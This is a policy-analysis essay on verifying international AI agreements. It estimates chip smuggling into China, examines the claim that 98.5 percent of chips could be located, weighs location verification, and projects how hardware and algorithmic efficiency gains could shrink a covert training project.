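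The company using a chip often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies, so they barely appear in ownership records. Chip accounting can therefore be complete and correct about a rented chip without showing who is using it or for what. A company's compute can also be hard to estimate precisely, even when it publishes its power use. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

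### Smuggling as a test

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so American authorities have good reason to learn where those chips go. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Her interview appeared in the October 2026 newsletter of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The estimate is not CSET's own and probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose central estimate is 466,000 chips. Because many were newer models, those chips amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 percent of the world's stock.

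Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first collected cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for allegations that might be false or overstated, then increased it for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for buyers who bypass those sellers, which gave 700,000.

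The first method's estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10 percent, the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80 percent.

Epoch AI compares its result with earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

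| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its grey-market method from CNAS.

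Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest US indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs records can differ for innocent reasons, such as the two countries classifying the same goods differently. But it does show that smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates could leave traces in official statistics.

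Individual documents reveal far fewer chips. Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records for *Covert Compute*, a report by the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 showed another 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which would buy around 440 chips at the price the universities paid. Together, the two findings come to about 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they cover only six months of government records and count only chips that a document names.

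The closest thing to a real inspection was Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer, in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the auditors found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that "substantially" all of the chips had been identified during visits to more warehouses, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

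Whichever account is right, the manufacturer's first count came up 37 percent short, even though it knew the customer and had a good idea of the number of chips. If the chips were in warehouses all along, a large gap in a chip count can have an innocent explanation. The missing Megaspeed chips make up about 39 percent of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of cases, though its model allowed for the possibility that none had reached China.

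Grunewald describes another case in which comparing chip sales with the power available to the buyer could have raised the alarm. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Running them would have taken over 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres had only a few hundred megawatts in total. This kind of check requires no access to the buyer's premises.

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips alone is about a third, but it leaves out capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* used both supply and demand to estimate China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If Grunewald's share applies to a total of that size, smuggled and remotely accessed chips together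 come to somewhat over a million H100-equivalents.

Smuggled and rented chips cause different problems for an inspector. Rented chips are where the records put them, and renting them is generally legal. A smuggled chip may still be recorded under the name of the company that first bought it. The sum above then wrongly counts it as located, so the remainder looks smaller than it is. Inspectors therefore have to verify declared chips as well as search for undeclared ones. In its work on smuggling, CNAS (2025) proposed notifying US officials of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would at least keep the records up to date after the first sale.

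Smuggling is an imperfect stand-in for cheating on an AI agreement. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so American investigators could expect little help there, whereas parties to an agreement would have to give each other access. But a government that broke an agreement could hold back chips it already had, so it would not need smugglers.

### The claim that governments could locate 98.5 percent

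In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China regulate AI jointly. Its planners are much more optimistic about chip accounting than the open data alone would justify. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports the planners' estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors would find the rest using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for the plan, likewise say that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare.

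Researchers using public sources have located only about half as much, but that does not refute the estimate, because they cannot demand customer records or enter buildings. Smuggling is stronger evidence against it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 3 percent of the world's chips have been smuggled, which is twice the remainder in Plan A, and customer records are least reliable for those chips. One possible reply is that many smuggled chips now run in large commercial data centres, where the Chinese government could find and declare them. The estimate would then depend on how much the government chose to hold back, which cannot be determined from sales records.

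The number of chips left over also depends on whose chips the percentage covers. Astral Codex Ten applies 98.5 percent both to all existing chips and to China's alone. The remaining 1.5 percent would be 300,000 H100-equivalents out of a world stock of 20 million, but only about 40,000 out of ChinaTalk's total for China. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is about sixteen times that 40,000.

Even if the 98.5 percent is right, the remainder grows with the stock:

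| Share of chips located | Unlocated, from a stock of 20 million | Unlocated, from a stock of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600,000 | 6,000,000 |
| 98.5% | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 99.5% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99.95% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.995% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the stock doubled every year, it would grow from 20 million to 200 million in a little over three years, and the same 1.5 percent error could leave ten times as much compute undetected. Satellites find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody hides them. To keep the unlocated remainder down to that size, inspectors would have to locate 99.95 percent of the smaller stock and 99.995 percent of the larger one.

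These are upper limits on the size of a covert project. Some of the unlocated chips would be broken, in transit or wrongly recorded, and the rest might belong to many unconnected owners. Still, the limits are high. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, 300,000 H100-equivalents together could do that much computation in a little over an hour.

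The percentage of chips that are hidden is the better measure for Plan A, which lets AI development continue in monitored data centres. A covert project with 1.5 percent of the chips would have about one sixty-sixth of the compute available to everyone else, however many chips there were in total. Under a halt, the absolute number of hidden chips matters instead.

The percentage of chips that inspectors miss can also fall over time. Once an agreement starts, they can follow each new chip from the factory, which is much easier than reconstructing years of past sales. Suppose they miss 1.5 percent of an initial 20 million chips but only 0.1 percent of the next 180 million. That leaves 480,000 chips unaccounted for. If the agreement instead starts when the stock has already reached 200 million, and inspectors again miss 1.5 percent, 3 million chips are unaccounted for.

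### Location verification

Accounting would be much easier if chips' locations could be verified. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* examined several ways to do this and found methods based on signal delay the most promising. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with an authenticated identity. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the test can rule out distant places but cannot give an exact position.

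CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, assesses these signals alongside the alternatives. It covers physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and finds that only signal-delay checks and physical inspections are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then compares the costs of those two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them.

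CSET is lukewarm about location verification overall. It expects verification to give investigators leads, which it recommends following up with physical inspections, and to make smuggling more expensive. It considers the cost of verification feasible but not trivial, and it finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have had too little attention. CSET's lead author told Tavenner that nobody can know in advance how much smuggling the added expense to smugglers would deter.

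CSET assessed the method as a way to enforce export controls, where the main task is to learn whether a chip has left the country it was sold to. An AI agreement would also need a way to detect a government moving chips from a declared site to an undeclared one in the same region. The method could miss such a move, because even a one-millisecond reply shows only that a chip is within 150 kilometres. Inspectors would still have to visit the declared site and count the chips.

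Chips already sold are the larger difficulty. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, so these chips may not need new hardware. But somebody has to install the update and keep the chip connected, and an owner with something to hide would have no reason to do either. Inspectors know something has changed when a registered chip stops replying, but they get no such warning about a chip that was never registered.

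The main US proposal would not cover much of the existing stock of chips. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defence bill, would require a security mechanism on advanced chips. In the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the requirement would take effect within a year of the act becoming law and would cover chips exported to, re-exported to, or transferred within a foreign country. Chips that stayed with their present owners abroad would be exempt, as would chips that never left the United States.

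## How fast hardware shrinks the facility

Each new generation of AI chips does more computing per watt, per dollar and per square metre. A covert project that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents can therefore fit into a smaller building every year, with a smaller electricity supply, even if its algorithms never improve. Performance per watt matters most for detection, because the main outward signs of a computing site are its power supply and cooling.

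### Measured rates

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whole facilities. It compiles public data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fits trends to the 57 that started operating between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked in the top ten at the time. Their performance per watt rose 34% a year, so a facility of fixed capacity needed about a quarter less power each year.

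Few of the underlying power figures came from owners, who reported one for only 15 percent of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues used a formula:

power = rated chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The 2.03 figure covers other computing equipment, such as processors and network switches. Estimates closely matched reported figures where both existed. But the formula uses the same 2.03 for every kind of chip, so it cannot show whether the other equipment has improved more slowly than the chips. That could matter a good deal, because Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the chips' share of an AI data centre's power at only about 40 percent.

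| Quantity | Data | Yearly factor (90% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt, 16-bit | Leading supercomputers, 2019 to March 2025 | 1.34 (1.25 to 1.43) | Pilz and colleagues |
| Performance per watt, 16-bit, company-owned systems only | Same period | 1.27 (1.23 to 1.31) | Pilz and colleagues |
| Performance per chip, 16-bit | Same period | 1.60 (1.49 to 1.71) | Pilz and colleagues |
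| Performance per dollar, 16-bit | Same period | 1.36 (1.29 to 1.42) | Pilz and colleagues |
| Performance per dollar, adjusted for number format | 24 chip models sold from 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 (1.36 to 1.66) | Epoch AI |

The last row, the newest estimate of price-performance, is based on three years of uneven growth. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity a dollar bought grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That switch accounts for most of the 49 percent annual growth. Over a longer period, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026), performance per dollar has grown 1.32-fold a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. At 2025 prices, the chips for a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents cost around $310 million. By 2030, the same capacity would cost about $42 million if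 price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, and $67 million if it grows 1.36-fold.

Computing capacity per rack is much less documented. DataCenterNews reports that the chip designer AMD compares its racks each year with a 2024 baseline, but AMD measures performance per watt, and its 2026 result combines measurements with modelled estimates. The closest substitute is performance per chip. If the number of chips per square metre stays constant, the floor area needed for a given capacity falls 1.6-fold a year, while the power falls only 1.34-fold, so heat per square metre rises by about 19 percent a year. This slightly helps anyone searching satellite images, because the building shrinks faster than the cooling equipment beside it.

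### The 1.6-fold figure in MIRI's report

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the gain in performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year, citing Epoch AI. Over four years, that rate gives a 6.6-fold gain, compared with 3.2-fold at 1.34-fold a year.

Epoch AI's own figures for annual growth in computation per watt are lower than 1.6-fold. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a 1.4-fold annual gain for leading chips, which doubles efficiency every two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview repeats the 40 percent but puts the doubling time at 2.7 years, which would mean 29 percent a year. In the overview's own example, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), a gain of 1.32-fold a year,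 which is closer to the lower rate.

Data on the largest data centres provide another rough check. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months and the record for IT power every ten. The ratio of the two growth rates implies that capacity per megawatt grows 1.43-fold a year, though rounding in the doubling times alone means the figure could be anywhere from 1.26 to 1.63.

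The 1.6 figure happens to match the yearly gain in performance per chip, which differs from the gain per watt because newer chips also draw more power. It is hard to defend as a per-watt rate unless one also counts the gains from switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

### How number formats change the rate

A chip uses a fixed number of bits to represent each value. Using fewer bits makes the values less precise, but they take up less memory and the chip can process them faster. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the operations per second. AI developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s, then moved to 16-bit, and have since been moving to 8-bit.

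A forecaster who measures performance per watt in one format throughout leaves this shift out, and one who takes the fastest format each chip supports includes it. For the leading supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found these yearly gains:

| Format | Yearly gain in performance per watt (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, from July 2021 | 1.26 (1.20 to 1.32) |
| 16-bit | 1.34 (1.25 to 1.43) |
| Fastest available among 32-, 16- and 8-bit | 1.51 (1.39 to 1.63) |

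A single halving of precision explains the gap between the last two rows. The resulting doubling, spread over six years, adds about 12 percent a year, and 1.34 × 1.12 is 1.50. Extending the 1.51 trend into the 2030s therefore means expecting another halving every six years. According to Epoch AI's overview, there is little or no room for that, since common formats have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits. A project that could do its work in 4-bit arithmetic might still get one more doubling, which is safer to add once than to build into a yearly rate.

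The choice of number format also affects the count of H100-equivalents. The Chinese supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues listed in March 2025 had 21 percent of the capacity of the American ones in 16-bit operations, but only 13 percent in H100-equivalents, which they calculated from the lowest precision each chip supports. The share presumably fell because more of the Chinese chips lacked fast 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's price-performance series avoids most of this problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so doubling the speed by halving the precision leaves the result unchanged.

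### A worked example from Omaha

Epoch AI's figures for Google's Omaha data centre also imply a yearly rate. The lines below give the site's H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, first for the three buildings now open and then for the five that Epoch AI projects by July 2028.

June 2026: 199,000 ÷ 237 = 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt

July 2028: 904,000 ÷ 395 = 2,290 H100-equivalents per megawatt

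Capacity per megawatt would rise 2.73-fold in just under 2.1 years, or 1.63-fold a year. That looks like support for MIRI's figure, but the calculation averages over buildings with chips of very different ages. Epoch AI thinks the site uses four models of Google's TPU, the company's own AI chip. Each building has 79 megawatts of IT power, so they are easy to compare if the older ones keep the chips they have:

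| Building | Opening date | H100-equivalents added | Per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The gain is 1.58-fold a year from the first building to the third and 1.86-fold a year from the third to the fifth. The site average does not show this acceleration. It would also have grown at a different rate if Google had built the five buildings in a different order or at different sizes, even with the same chips on the market.

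The faster half of the trend is also a forecast, because the land for the fourth and fifth buildings was still empty in May 2026. Epoch AI's projection uses its own expectations about which chips Google will have when they are built and how efficient those chips will be, so it is not independent evidence on chip efficiency. Even for the existing buildings, Epoch AI inferred the chip models, and a wrong guess would change the result. The 57 supercomputers are a better basis for a general rate, although Omaha suggests that current chips may be improving faster than the long-run trend.

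### What drives the gains, and what could run out

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the growth mainly to more transistors per chip, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. Lower-precision number formats and tensor cores (circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices) also contributed. These improvements differ in how much they help a hidden facility and how long they can continue.

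Some of the growth in performance per chip comes from making chips bigger. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100, with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain per unit of silicon over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year. A larger chip saves some space, but it also draws more power, so it does little to reduce the heat a covert site must get rid of.

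Smaller transistors use less power per operation. Dean credited the move from one TSMC manufacturing process to the next with a 1.7-fold efficiency gain, by far the largest part of the improvement he expected between Blackwell and Rubin. But manufacturers already work at scales approaching individual atoms, and Dean thought the usual 1.35-fold yearly gain was getting harder to achieve. He expected AI-designed chips to help only slightly by the end of 2027, raising the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's efficiency.

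Thermodynamics also limits how efficient chips can become, but engineering and cost will slow progress long before that limit does. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, by Epoch AI's figures, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules. Even if one operation involved erasing 10,000 bits, the chip would be using over 20,000 times the minimum energy.

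More efficient buildings can save only a little more power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of AI data centres (total power divided by the power used by computing equipment) fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. PUE cannot go below 1, so a perfect building would save only another 9 percent. With Epoch AI's peak PUE values of 1.2 to 1.4, the saving would be 17 to 29 percent, but it could still be made only once.

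Standard measures of chip progress may understate the gains from better memory and better links between chips. A chip running a finished model, rather than training one, often spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. One year's result does not establish a trend, but a covert project that relied on AI agents for its research would get more from new chips than a count of H100-equivalents implies.

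### What a 10-megawatt building can hold

Satellite searches can usually find a facility that draws about 10 megawatts if nobody hides it, so it is useful to know how much computing power a facility of that size can hold. Today that depends on the age of its chips. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and similar chips on about 300 megawatts, or about 6,700 chips per 10 megawatts. All the AI chips sold as of 2025 amount to some 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that they would need about 30 gigawatts. That is also about 6,700 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts.

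A building filled with new chips holds nearly twice as many H100-equivalents. Omaha's third building has 1,410 per megawatt of IT power. At that density, a 10-megawatt facility would hold about 11,700, with 20 percent added to IT power for cooling and other overheads. In April 2025, Dean forecast 700 watts per H100-equivalent for 2026, which would allow 14,300 in a facility of the same power. The table starts from 12,000 at the end of 2026 and applies each yearly rate for four years.

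| Yearly gain in performance per watt | H100-equivalents in 10 MW, end of 2030 | Power for 12,000 H100-equivalents, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | 12,000 | 10 MW |
| 1.26 (8-bit) | 30,000 | 4.0 MW |
| 1.34 (16-bit) | 39,000 | 3.1 MW |
| 1.51 (fastest format) | 62,000 | 1.9 MW |
| 1.6 (MIRI's report) | 79,000 | 1.5 MW |

The 16-bit rate is the most reasonable central estimate because it excludes a source of growth that is running out. Its confidence interval gives a range of 29,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents. The rate could still be too low. If Omaha's fifth building opens as Epoch AI projects, new chips will reach 42,000 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts in mid-2028, but at the 1.34 rate they would not reach that level until 2031.

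If hardware improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, hardware progress alone would take almost eight years to bring a 10-megawatt project down to 1 megawatt, where it could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel. At a factor of 1.6 a year, it would take just under five years.

### Projects that cannot get new chips

Only projects that can buy the latest hardware get these gains. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would track every newly made AI chip, so a covert project would have only the chips it had kept out of the records beforehand. A halt to chip production would leave everyone with old chips. A ten-megawatt facility filled with H100s in 2025 would still have about 6,700 of them in 2030, or fewer once some have failed.

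A government with its own chip industry might do better, but not as well as the table shows. Dean expected China's domestically made chips to be around three years behind Nvidia's. If performance per watt lags by the same amount, a 10-megawatt building filled with these chips would hold the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s at the end of 2030, instead of 39,000.

Old chips remain usable. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Developers moved on because newer chips offered more computation per dollar and per watt. A covert project that couldn't buy newer chips would have no such reason to stop using its old ones. But its electricity use would stay high even as chips on the open market improved. A project with only A100s needs about three times as much power as one with B200s for the same computation.

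## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

A covert project that cannot buy new chips can still use new algorithms, because better training methods also work on old hardware. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved faster than hardware. At the threefold yearly rate Scher and colleagues assume, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 81-fold in four years, while performance per watt improves only about 3.2-fold.

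Threefold is one of many published estimates of the yearly reduction, which range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Over four years, the lowest would cut the compute needed by a factor of 7 and the highest by a factor of 13 million. Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Some count only improvements to model design, while others include better training data, or methods that let a new model learn from a stronger one. A small secret project would benefit from some of these more than from others.

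### Reading a rate from past models

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to track the least compute needed each year to reach a fixed score. For example, AlexNet was a leading image classifier in 2012. By 2019, developers could match its performance with 97.7 percent less compute, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. That is a 44-fold reduction in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

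Comparing the training compute of models with similar scores works less well for language models, because few of them have both similar scores and known training compute. A single pair can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If compute needs fell fivefold every month, they would fall about 240-million-fold in a year. Anson Ho gives this example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence.

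Most researchers therefore fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

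C = k log F + b

The slope k is the capability a developer gains from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same training recipe at several sizes within each family. The average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of each date. The yearly reduction in compute for a fixed capability is

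exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer a lot. The estimated reduction is fourfold from the Llama 2 models alone and twentyfold from the Llama 3.1 models. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

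### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the subject. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted the text in two standard collections. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A recalculation with updated data later widened that range to between 1.5 and 64, according to the Epoch AI review.

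The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, in which they train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Newer estimates include at least some of the gains from post-training, and most are higher than the study's.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured capability by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3.5-fold a year. Its estimate of how much compute matters rests on just two model families. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher drew lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each capability level with the least training compute, and found reductions of 16- to 60-fold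 a year. Scher's overall estimate was twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. After reviewing the other estimates, Anson Ho settled on tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but added that the answer might change from day to day. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites the whole range from 3 to 60.

Part of the rise since 2024 may be real. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived late that year. The Epoch AI review cites an estimate that reasoning improved the early models' scores on science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Spread over two years, that gain would raise a threefold yearly rate to about 9.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four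 measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Extending the faster rate into the 2030s therefore means expecting more discoveries of that size.

Measurement problems may account for some of the rest. Developers rarely disclose how much compute post-training takes, so outsiders cannot work out how efficient it has become. Developers also train their models on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. Even the 2024 figure depends on the assumption that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has worked on several of these estimates, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

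*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares the 2024 study's halving time of eight months with two other well-known figures, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and a rate of threefold a year from a study of prices. All three imply halving times of six to eight months. This agreement is weak confirmation because the price study concerns the cost of running models, which can change at a different rate from the cost of training them.

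### The falling price of a fixed capability

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices that companies charged to run models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and providers competed. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and offer as a service. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year, which left an algorithmic gain of around threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their estimate for one test of graduate-level science questions, 3.22-fold a year with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and notes that the rate varies a lot with the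 score chosen.

The price of using a model can fall while the compute used to train it rises, and vice versa. A developer can train a small model on far more data than the most compute-efficient amount, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier developers now exceed the most compute-efficient ratio of data to model size by up to 100 times for this reason. Reasoning models, by contrast, reach a given score with less training but use more compute on each answer. This is one reason the price of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the price of any fixed score was falling.

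Training compute is therefore the relevant measure for a covert project that wants to train a new model. If the project mainly wants to run copies of an existing model, the price trend is more relevant, but only after subtracting the part due to better hardware, so that the forecast does not count better chips twice.

### Experiments that change one thing at a time

All the rates above come from comparing models that differ in many ways at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers train two models that differ in only one component, then calculate the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to get the same result.

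*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest article published by Epoch AI, describes one such study. A team at the University of Chicago added innovations to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's size. Three of them together gave a 3.5-fold gain even in this small model. Another, multi-query attention, gave no gain in training, although it has become important in large models because it saves memory. The team compared these results with a published estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, gave 10- to 50-fold gains at large scale. Josephson concluded that the biggest advances need a lot of compute before they produce gains. But the team ran its own tests at only one model size and relied on other people's papers for the rest of its evidence.

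Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the idea on models of several sizes. They first removed the innovations in a small modern transformer one by one. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains, including that from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but together the innovations delivered only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for components they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to 76-fold. By comparison, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

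Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a 352-fold gain. Better advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, published in 2022, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the three give a gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

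The 352-fold figure is the weak point of this reconstruction. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the slopes by a quarter, the two changes whose benefits grew with scale still accounted for most of the total.

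### Why a small project may gain less

A *scale-dependent improvement* is one whose gain grows with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes results from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, in which the transformer reduced the compute needed about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubled the gain, so a project that trains with a tenth of the compute should get about half the gain.

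The rate of efficiency gain measured at the frontier therefore overstates the rate for a project that stays small. Training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so developers have gained from using old inventions at larger scale as well as from new ones. A project that stays small gains only from the new ones. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the frontier, but every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Even the 13-month figure may be too short, because Forethought spreads a 155-fold gain over the eight years from 2017. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which shares an author with the Gundlach paper, spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling about every 18 months.

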